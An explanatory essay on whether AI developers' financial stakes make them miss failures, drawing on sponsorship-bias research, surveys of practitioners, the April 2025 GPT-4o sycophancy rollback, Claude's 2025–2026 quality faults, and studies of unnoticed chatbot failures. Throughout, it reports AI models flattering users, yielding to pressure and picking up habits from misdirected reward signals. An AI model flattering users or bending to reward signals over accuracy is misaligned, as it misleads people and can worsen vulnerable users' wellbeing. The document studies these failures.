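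Studies sponsored by the manufacturer more often found that the product worked. Posts about the review that Altmetric collected give a risk ratio of 1.27, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies had a favourable result, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would too. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the whole confidence interval, the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, is above 1. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said in the Sydney Morning Herald's *Big pharma funding biases drug trials in favour of a sponsor's product* (2017) that sponsored studies were about 30% more likely to have results and conclusions that favoured the sponsor.

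Lundh and colleagues also asked whether a study's written conclusions matched its results. They matched less often in sponsored studies, with a risk ratio of 0.83 and an interval of 0.70 to 0.98. This is the weaker finding, because only six papers had examined the question and the upper end of the interval is close to 1. But it concerns a different kind of fault, in which the results are reported but the written conclusions are more favorable than the results justify.

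Standard checks for bias in medical research, such as whether patients and doctors knew who was getting the real drug, did not account for the difference between sponsored and other studies. A sponsored study could pass them all and still favour the sponsor. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor may influence the outcome: how it frames the question, designs and conducts the study, and analyses the data, which results it reports, and the "spin" in its conclusions. If a company compares its painkiller with a weak dose of a rival's, the result will favour the company even if everyone who then runs the trial is careful and honest.

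The review does not show that having a stake makes people miss failures, because a company could notice bad results and choose not to report them. Nobody assigned sponsors to drugs at random, the way Babcock and Loewenstein's group assigned sides. Companies might pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success. Sponsored studies would then come out better even if nobody was biased. The 19 papers on how large the benefit looked, rather than whether there was one, varied too much for the reviewers to combine. The review does establish a regular difference between the results of interested and independent testing, in an industry with far more rules about testing than AI has.

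### Three comparisons of AI workers with the public

The figures people most often have on AI come from opinion surveys. In 2025, Pew Research Center published a survey of more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 experts living in the United States who had published on AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), which compares Pew's findings with its own, reports that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term effect. Most of the experts expected AI to help medical care and the economy, while the public was mostly pessimistic. The gap is "night and day" according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, in September 2025.

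Loakman and Lin's own survey is much smaller and mainly European. In 2025 they collected usable answers from 76 practitioners (academics and company staff who work on AI) and 212 members of the public. They recruited participants through university email lists, industry contacts, social media and a survey-swapping website. The question with the most obvious connection to money was whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available material, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, without explicit informed consent. Among practitioners, 31% were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin discuss this as a question about copyright, though the wording did not mention copyright and covers much material whose owners may not mind its use.

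The paper reasonably suggests that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, because jobs in AI pay well and getting to a successful product faster can lead to higher pay or promotion. Even so, 64% of the practitioners opposed training without consent. The question is also about what companies should be allowed to do, so somebody can answer it either way without having missed anything about how a system behaves.

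In Loakman and Lin's survey, 83% of public respondents and 46% of practitioners were negative about AI's effect on society today. Looking ten years ahead, 51% of practitioners were negative and 33% were favourable. Pew's experts were much more optimistic. Both the practitioners and Pew's experts have a professional interest in AI, so that interest alone cannot explain the optimism Pew found. Differences in country, recruitment method and survey year may all have mattered.

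The third comparison comes from Anthropic, which in August 2026 put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The average worker estimated that AI could cover 28% of their working time, and the average staff member estimated 75%.

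According to the Korean summary, the two groups also had similar views of what AI can do *now*. This comparison is the most relevant to failures, and the gap between the groups nearly disappears in it. If a stake in Anthropic kept its staff from seeing the present limits of AI, we would expect them to credit today's systems with more abilities than the public does. The test is indirect, though, because a list of abilities is weak evidence of how often a system gets a particular thing wrong, and two groups can agree because both have overlooked the same problem.

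The staff's forecasts also include bad news. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the connection was about equally strong. An employee who predicts both enormous progress and serious job losses is not simply promoting the product.

### Other causes of the same gaps

Money and career are one possible cause of these differences. People who work on AI also chose that work, know more about AI, and use it more. Any of these would shift the survey results in the same direction.

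An engineer may expect more of AI because she understands how it works and how fast it has improved, or because she has worked with models before their release at a company like Anthropic. Loakman and Lin's method cannot separate the effect of this knowledge from that of a financial or career stake in AI. They removed anyone who claimed to be a practitioner but rated their own understanding of AI below the middle of a five-point scale, so everyone left in the group had both the knowledge and the job. Among their public respondents, 30% worked in technology outside AI, and their answers showed no statistically significant difference from everyone else's. General technical skill therefore does not seem to explain why practitioners are more favourable, although knowledge of AI in particular still might.

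Pew's figures from February 2026 suggest that, among people outside the field, knowing more about AI is only weakly linked to approving of it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, argues that people's values and trust in institutions shape their support for AI or resistance to it, as well as their knowledge. The same person may welcome AI that helps a doctor read a scan and object to AI that helps the police watch a street. But people learn much less about AI from hearing about it than from building it, so these results cannot rule out knowledge as a cause of the gap between experts and everybody else.

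Sacher and colleagues lean towards experience as the explanation. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. When the researchers fed people's answers into an economic model, the median American's beliefs implied growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to that difference. If AI saves programmers more time than it saves nurses, the staff may be describing their own work accurately but expecting too much of AI in other people's work. But the time savings are people's own estimates, and an employee who wants the product to be useful may overestimate them. The measure of experience would then partly reflect the employee's stake in the product. The researchers also published their interpretation through a company that has an interest in its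 staff being seen as well informed rather than biased.

Evidence about people outside the company is mixed on whether using AI makes them hopeful about it. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that Anthropic (2026) ran in late 2025, job loss was the most common fear in every state. *Anthropic Survey Reveals Public's AI Hopes and Fears* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 70% of respondents who did not use AI worried about it, compared with 54% of daily users. So a sizeable gap can exist even among people who mostly have no stake in an AI company. But in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a survey of Claude users, those who reported the largest gains in speed were more worried about losing jobs to AI. Heavy users may be less worried overall, while those who see the largest effects are more worried.

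Self-selection is the hardest cause to rule out. People who think AI is useless or harmful seldom apply to build it, and those who come to think so may leave. Someone who was enthusiastic about AI as a student will be enthusiastic as an employee, even if the salary has not changed their opinions. Selection can also work the other way. Loakman and Lin suppose that some practitioners who view AI negatively stay in the field to improve its direction, and some staff at AI companies are more alarmed than the public.

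The public has a stake too. Loakman and Lin note that many jobs outside AI are under growing threat of replacement. An illustrator who no longer gets commissions has as much to gain or lose from the answer about training data as an engineer with shares in the company. In the lawsuit experiment, the motorcyclists and the drivers were both biased, in opposite directions, and only the people who had not yet learned their side judged as neutral people did. We cannot tell from a gap between two interested groups which of them is further from the truth.

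Several comparisons would do better. A survey could put the same questions to academics and company staff with the same training, whom Loakman and Lin combined into one group. It could also follow people from before they took a job in AI until after they left. A review on the Cochrane model could collect evaluations of the same AI system by its developer and by independent researchers, and count how often each found a given fault. These designs would account for selection or for knowledge, but only random assignment accounts for all differences between the groups. Researchers could give a few hundred engineers the same set of chatbot conversations, in which specialists had already agreed on the failures. A randomly chosen half would learn before reading that they would earn a bonus if the system launched, and the other half would learn this after marking the failures they saw. The difference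 between the two groups' results would be the effect of the stake on noticing.

Such a trial would also separate optimism about AI's future from mistakes about how a system behaves today, which the opinion surveys run together. A doctor can be confident that a new treatment will save thousands of lives and still be the first to spot its side effects. Loakman and Lin note that inaccurate information was among the most pressing concerns about AI in both Pew's survey and their own, so Pew's optimistic experts were evidently still aware of one of AI's most common failures.

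### What a tester's silence is worth

Even so, suppose a financial or career stake does cause testers to miss more problems. The calculation below uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate how much that should change what an outsider believes when a company reports no problems.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI systems, 200 have a certain serious failure, so before any test, the chance that a given system has it is 20%. A tester examines every system and never raises a false alarm, so the 800 sound systems go unreported. If the tester misses 10% of real failures, 20 faulty systems also go unreported, and they make up 2.4% of the 820 unreported systems. If the tester misses 60%, 120 of the 920 unreported systems are faulty, or 13%.

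Written as a formula, where *p* is the chance of a failure before the test and *m* is the share of failures that the tester misses:

chance of a failure after silence = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

The numerator is the number of faulty systems that the tester missed. The denominator is that number plus the number of sound systems, which the tester correctly did not flag. The table shows the result for three starting points.

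| Chance of a failure before the test | Tester misses 10% | Tester misses 60% | Tester misses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 3.1% | 5% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 13.0% | 20% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 37.5% | 50% |

In the middle row, the risk after the second tester reports no failures is more than five times the risk after the first tester reports none, but it is still below the initial 20%. Under these assumptions, a tester's silence can never raise the risk above its starting point, and if the tester misses every failure, the risk stays the same. A stake in the result makes silence less reassuring, but it isn't evidence that anything is wrong. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a product must be faulty because the company tested it itself.

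The estimated chance of a failure before testing matters as much as who does the testing. For a system that does one simple task and resembles many that have worked well, 5% may be a fair estimate, and if even a poor tester reports no problem, the risk is only about 3%. For a new kind of system in a hospital, a person might start at 50%, and the same report would leave the risk at more than one in three. Two people who agree about how biased developers are can therefore still disagree about whether to worry.

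Allowing for false alarms barely changes what we can infer from a tester's silence. If the tester wrongly reports failures in 10% of the sound systems, it still reports nothing for 720 of the 800, and the two results in the middle row become 2.7% and 14.3%. But false alarms do make reports less reliable. Without them, every report is right, whereas at a 10% rate the careful tester reports 180 real failures and 80 imaginary ones, so about three in ten of these reports are wrong. Testers with a stake in success have little reason to invent failures, so when a developer admits to one, outsiders can usually believe it.

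The same arithmetic shows when a second tester helps. Suppose the developer's tester misses 60% of faulty systems, and an outsider then examines the same systems and misses 80%. If the outsider's misses are unrelated to the developer's, both testers miss only 96 of the 200 faulty systems. The risk that a system is faulty when neither tester reports a failure is then 10.7%, down from 13% with the developer's tester alone. If the outsider can find only failures that the developer's tester has already found, the risk stays at 13%. Outsiders therefore need not be better than developers to be useful, provided that they miss different things.

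## How a failure passes a developer's tests

A tester who catches a failure that everyone else misses helps only if the people who decide on the release act on the warning. OpenAI's sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 is unusually well documented, with published accounts from both the company and the New York Times.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had given five major updates in about a year. For each update, engineers tried many small training changes separately and then combined them. This time they wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data.

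One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose a woman tells the chatbot that she is about to resign by text message. She may well rate an answer that praises her courage above one that suggests waiting until morning, because she presses the button before she finds out how her boss reacts. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

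Each of the new changes to GPT-4o had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the model's main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Testing changes one at a time cannot reveal a fault that appears only when they are combined, so only checks of the finished model could have caught it.

OpenAI ran four kinds of check. The evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations included some questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to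 block a launch. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Doubts came only from the hands-on testers, some of whom worried more about the new tone and style than about flattery.

The company started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff reviewed user feedback and other early signs over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

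### The version called HH

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH clearly won the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. OpenAI had tracked how often people used ChatGPT since 2023, and by April 2025 how often they returned had become an important measure of success.

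Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH. One member told the reporters that HH had felt off to the team because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team set up a channel on the workplace messaging service Slack to discuss the sycophancy.

The two accounts agree that users in the trial liked the update, experienced testers had reservations, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. They differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but the three employees remembered a discussion about it. Both could be true if the team talked about sycophancy among themselves and passed on a vaguer objection. OpenAI also listed "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures, but did not mention that HH had brought people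 back more often.

The accounts also describe the remedy differently. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, a late-March update called GG, was sycophantic as well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company went back no further than GG because it did not want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

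OpenAI had no measure of flattery, so it did not notice how strong the flattery in HH was. But its staff had noticed that something was wrong, and the decision-makers gave the staff's judgement less weight than users' ratings. Whichever account of the warning is right, OpenAI mainly underweighted the failure rather than overlooking it. It also had a standard to judge by. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that the company's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy. Even the lack of a measure was partly a matter of priorities, because OpenAI was still working on one and its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI more clearly weighed the flattery when it returned to GG, since by then it knew about the problem and kept some of it in exchange for other benefits. Whether it gave the flattery *too little* weight depends on how much harm GG did. GG remained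 the default for hundreds of millions of people, some of whose families later sued.

An A/B test compares two whole versions, so it can't show which difference users liked. HH had other improvements, and people may have returned for those despite the flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) isolated the flattery in an experiment with 1,510 American adults, who chatted with a chatbot for a few minutes about decisions such as how much money to invest or give away. Some of the chatbots had an extra instruction to make participants feel confident about the choice they were leaning towards. Participants found these chatbots slightly *less* useful and less enjoyable, and were, if anything, less keen to use them again. A short conversation about an economic task is very different from confiding in a chatbot every night. But if ChatGPT's users react similarly, OpenAI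 might have seen a warning sign if it had tested the flattery separately from the rest of the update.

### Three faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained for weeks, but the company's evaluations did not clearly show what was wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problems to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

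On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending some ordinary requests to servers meant for very long documents. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they share traffic among servers, and in the worst hour two days later, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people using Claude Code, a programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Someone whose request reached a wrong server was likely to get the same server again, so a few people had persistent trouble while others had none.

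On 25 August the company misconfigured another group of servers, which caused Claude to occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code.

The third fault was the hardest to find. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how probable every possible next token is, then picks at random from the likely ones. Several chips share this calculation, and to save time engineers had used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results and left out the most probable token. A repair made in December 2024 had accidentally hidden the problem. In August 2025 engineers believed they had fixed the original cause, so they removed the repair and exposed the deeper fault. The fault appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging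 tools were switched on, and the same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time.

Anthropic gives several reasons why it was slow to find the faults. Users always send some complaints, and the first ones in August looked like the usual variation. The three faults caused different symptoms on different systems, so the reports seemed contradictory. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, which made the faults harder to detect in an evaluation. The company's privacy rules also limit when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with what looked like a routine server change.

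An average can hide such a fault. Suppose Claude normally completes 80% of programming tasks, but only 50% of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate falls to 79.8%. Chance alone typically moves the result of a 1,000-task evaluation by more than a point, so nobody could distinguish this drop from noise. If 16% are misrouted, the rate falls to 75.2%, and the evaluation would probably reveal the fault, but only if Anthropic sent the test tasks through the same servers as its customers' requests.

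Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault began, but the correction did not reach most of the platforms that offer Claude until 16 September. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. By its own account, Anthropic had not noticed the faults themselves, even after it knew that users were unhappy. OpenAI's testers, by contrast, had felt before the launch that something was wrong, and more debugging would not have changed the decision to go ahead.

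### Harms too rare for a trial

Some harms appear only after release because they are rare. The following calculation is an illustration, as OpenAI has described its own trial group as small without giving its size.

Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000, and the developer first tries it on 5,000 people. Each person has a 99.999% chance of escaping harm. The chance that all 5,000 escape is 0.99999 to the power of 5,000, or about 95%, so the trial has only about a 5% chance of including even one case. If 500 million people then use the update, roughly the number who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, it will seriously harm about 5,000 of them.

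In general, where *r* is the share of users harmed and *n* is the number of people in the trial:

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

| Users harmed | Chance that a trial of 5,000 includes a case | Cases among 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.3% | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39.3% | 50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% | 5,000 |

The developer would need about 300,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of the rarest harm. But one case proves little if the same thing also happens to people who never used the update. Suppose five users in 100,000 have a breakdown each month without the update, and six do with it. To have an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart by the usual statistical standard, the developer would need more than eight million people with the update and as many without it. A regulator, a university or a charity would need just as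 many.

The calculation applies at most partly to HH. Flattery was common in HH's answers, and users complained about it immediately, so a trial of 5,000 people would have contained plenty of it. Rarity could at most help explain why OpenAI did not foresee the severe effects on a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. The figures do not establish that the chatbot caused anyone's condition. At those rates, a trial of 5,000 would include three or four people in the first group and seven or eight in the second. But in early 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it could have missed them in a trial of any size.

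### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI added evaluations of sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. In October 2025, it added evaluations of unhealthy emotional dependence and of conversations about mental health.

By 2026, a year after HH, OpenAI was also checking for the right kind of problem by simulating long conversations. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a report released with the model, describes simulated users who press the model on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, with each message depending on the model's last answer. The new model did about as well as the previous one. In trials with real users, staff saw no increase in undesirable answers, but the company said that it still had to investigate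 why its evaluations and those trials gave different results.

A newer way to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release is to take a sample of real conversations, have the unreleased model write the next answer, and count how often it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares these forecasts with what happened after the release of several GPT-5 models. The simulation came closer to the true rate than deliberately difficult questions did in all four categories of forbidden content where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only two of the five where it changed less. A company can simulate 300,000 conversations without exposing anybody to an untested model, which helps it detect rare misbehaviour, but a simulated answer doesn't show what a person would have done after reading it. OpenAI's July 2026 report on GPT-5.6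 includes such forecasts and a test on errors that users had flagged.

Whether ChatGPT has become less sycophantic depends somewhat on the measure. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian press report, OpenAI's tests found sycophancy in 14.5% of GPT-4o's answers and in under 6% of those from GPT-5, which replaced it in August 2025. In early real use, the company measured a drop of 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. An independent audit of chatbots, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), also found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the ChatGPT interface, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Two snapshots of GPT-5, taken in August and October 2025, gave almost opposite results, so a good score may be a poor guide to the version people are using two months later.

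The problem persists in newer models. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user put pressure on eight widely used models over five messages, for example by insisting without new evidence that a colleague had missed a deadline on purpose. The models tended to give in as the pressure continued. This doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured those on which another model had already failed. They also scored whether a model acknowledged the user's feelings, and found that models instructed to put accuracy first tended to become cold and dismissive. A developer that measured only sycophancy would count this coldness as an improvement, and might repeat the mistake of April 2025 in the other direction.

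The industry as a whole shows little sign of progress. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. They found no significant trend since 2024. The Russian journalist Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users grew worse. OpenAI's improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is an exception, perhaps partly because GPT-4o performed so badly.

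It is less clear how much harm ordinary sycophancy does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who talked to the standard chatbot moved away from their initial leaning on average, even though the chatbot favoured it. They seem to have learned from its arguments and discounted its slant. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of this benefit. Even if a company could reasonably tolerate a little sycophancy in advice about savings, it could be wrong to tolerate it elsewhere. Anthropic's own check of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

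### Anthropic's second round of complaints

Anthropic responded to its 2025 faults by developing more sensitive evaluations, promising to run them continuously on the systems its customers use, and building tools to investigate complaints without reading more of users' private conversations, but Claude Code users were complaining again within six months.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made. On 4 March 2026 it lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude does before answering, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. On 26 March it began deleting Claude's older reasoning when a user returned to a session after an hour's break, to save time. This was meant to happen once, but a bug deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it was doing what it was doing.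 On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude worse at programming.

Neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems at first. The deletion bug had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by staff. Some staff were using a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. The instruction about length had also passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found a 3% drop only when they removed its lines one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations.

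The new faults were in the Claude Code product rather than the underlying servers, where the 2025 faults had been. Anthropic writes that it could immediately confirm that the servers were fine, which may be a benefit of its earlier reforms. But those reforms did not give the company a general ability to detect the problems its users were noticing. It took 34 days to reverse the lower reasoning setting, 15 to fix the deletion bug and four to withdraw the instruction. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions more widely, and release risky changes gradually.

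Unlike the other two changes, the lower reasoning setting was a deliberate choice. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company thought the trade-off worthwhile. Many users disagreed. Less reasoning also costs less to run, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports widespread suspicion that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic denied that it weakens its models to cope with demand, and the executive in charge of Claude Code said that users had complained about the cost of the higher setting. The company could have made the same decision to satisfy users or to save computing power, so outsiders can't tell from the decision which motive mattered.

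Nolan also describes a widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD. It found that in late February Claude began editing code before reading enough of it. Anthropic's executive replied that she had probably misread part of the data. The first of the three changes Anthropic later named came on 4 March, so either he was right or the company's explanation is incomplete.

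### Which of these causes come from a stake

Random variation, contradictory reports and privacy rules caused most of Anthropic's delay in finding the faults in 2025, and they would also have delayed a tester with no financial stake. If anything, Anthropic's stake pushed it to find the faults, since the people complaining were paying customers who could move to a competitor.

A reward signal can also go wrong without any commercial motive. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins so often. OpenAI had offered users a choice of personalities, and in training the "Nerdy" one it had unknowingly given high scores to metaphors about such creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to answers without that personality. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained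 that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked for a check on the creatures. GPT-5.5 still had the habit months later, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. The failure began as the one in April 2025 did, with a well-meant reward that had a side effect no evaluation measured.

OpenAI's financial stake more plausibly explains what it did with the information it had. The company judged ChatGPT partly by whether people came back, which matters to a business that needs subscribers and investors. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people return to a useful product. This is a fair point, since a public library counts its visitors too, but a library would have less reason to put that count ahead of its librarians' doubts. The pressure continued after the rollback. In October 2025, according to the same account, the head of ChatGPT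 told all employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

The members of the Model Behavior team were also paid by OpenAI, and they still noticed that something was wrong with HH. So a financial stake did not stop people from seeing the problem here, though it may have affected how much their warning counted. Similarly, the volunteers in the lawsuit experiments read the awkward facts but gave them too little weight.

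That also has an innocent explanation. Many organisations trust numbers over impressions, and a manager with no financial interest in ChatGPT might have made the same decision. The two explanations predict different behaviour in the reverse case, where the experts like an update but users rate it poorly. A manager who trusts numbers would hold that update back as readily as they launched HH, while one who wants to launch would side with the experts and release it. Neither account describes such a case, but OpenAI's release records would show whether there had been one.

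## Which failures users notice and which they miss

The complaints about ChatGPT's flattery and Claude's faults support step 3, the claim that other people can see failures developers miss. But we know about these failures largely because users noticed them. To find out how often users notice failures, researchers have to examine conversations whether or not anyone complained.

### Failures that nobody mentions

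*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) did this with WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. People got free access to the chatbot in exchange for letting the collectors publish their conversations without their names. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and mostly involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. From the English conversations, Potts and Sudhof removed explicit material, attempts to break the chatbot's rules and immediate refusals, then drew 100,000 at random from the rest.

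They found a failure in 62,557 of these conversations. They call a failure visible if the user reacted to it, for instance by correcting the chatbot, complaining or asking the same thing again, and invisible if the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Of the conversations with a failure, 79% had only invisible failures, 12% had only visible ones, and 9% had both. A developer that looked only for complaints and corrections would find about one in five of the failed conversations, even counting those with both kinds.

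Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into eight types, three of which are much more common than the rest. In a "confidence trap", the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete certainty and the user accepts it. For example, a student might ask for the date of a treaty, get the wrong year with an impressive reference, and copy it into an essay. In a "silent mismatch", the answer is competent but serves a different goal from the user's. A tenant who asks how to keep a flat warm might get sound advice on insulating walls that only the landlord is allowed to alter. In a "walkaway", the user ends the conversation with the problem unsolved. A woman might follow instructions for recovering a deleted photo, find that her phone has no such menu, and close the chat.

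The student has not noticed the failure and the woman has noticed it but told nobody, yet both cases count as invisible because the label depends on what users wrote, not what they thought. The 79% therefore measures how much a developer would miss by reading users' reactions. The share of failures that users themselves overlook may be much lower, because in the most common type, the walkaway, the user may well know that something went wrong.

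The invisible share of failures also varied with conversation length. In 63% of the sample, the user sent one message and got one answer, which left little opportunity to react. In longer conversations, the share fell to 50%, which is still high given that these users were already writing back and could easily have objected.

### How AI models did the labelling

Checking a single conversation can take hours of research if it concerns, say, complicated code. Potts and Sudhof each reviewed 100 conversations by hand to work out the types of failure, then had AI models do the labelling. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 first tagged each conversation with signals from a list of 63, such as the chatbot making a factual error or the user expressing frustration. Opus 4.6 then read a short report of the tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether there had been a failure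 and, if so, which type.

In a test on 10,000 conversations, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels they made this way. That figure is less reassuring because both models were reading the same report. When they worked from the conversations instead, they agreed only 75% of the time on whether a case was an invisible failure. Agreement was also modest on the tag for factual errors, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the labels are correct, since both models could make the same mistake.

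Both authors work at Bigspin AI, and Potts is also at Stanford University. They recommend their failure types to developers for monitoring products, so they may benefit if failures are common and hard to see. They have published their data and code, so others can check the labels.

Because the ChatGPT models in the sample are now very old, Potts and Sudhof sent 2,000 of the single-message requests to four models available in March 2026 to see whether the results still applied. Failures appeared in 41.7% of the original answers and under 10% of the new ones. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because there were no users to react to the new answers. Opus 4.6 was also judging its own answers and those of similar models. It was well suited to finding mistakes by much weaker models from 2023, but it may miss mistakes that models of its own generation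 tend to make, in which case the true failure rate for the new answers is higher.

Even a low failure rate produces many failures when a system is heavily used. Potts and Sudhof cite an estimate that people sent ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. At that volume, a 5% failure rate would mean 130 million faulty answers a day.

### Skilled users and silent ones

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, asked whether people who are good at using AI get better results from it. They sampled 1,000 conversations a month, from May 2023 to July 2025, from a larger version of WildChat. Their main results cover 20,969 conversations and leave out two unusual groups, one of them made up of thousands of requests based on a viral recipe for writing image prompts. An AI model rated the user's skill in each conversation as high, moderate, low or minimal.

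The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, and the least skilled in 24%. But 59% of the most skilled users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled. The table converts these percentages into numbers per 100 conversations.

| Per 100 conversations | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 64.0 | 24.0 |
| Visible failure | 37.8 | 2.9 |
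| Mixed | 12.1 | 0.6 |
| Invisible failure | 14.1 | 20.5 |

Skilled users had more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled users. Skilled users also pointed out many more failures, but they still left at least one unmentioned in about 26 of every 100 conversations, compared with about 21 for the least skilled (mixed and invisible rows combined).

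These results count against a simple version of step 3, in which outsiders see more failures because they don't share the developer's hopes for the product. The least skilled users are the furthest from the developer, and they did not react to about six in seven of the AI failures they encountered. The people who objected understood how to work with AI, and in that respect they resemble a developer's staff more than the general public. Skill still predicted visible failures when Potts and Sudhof controlled for conversation length, task difficulty and task subject.

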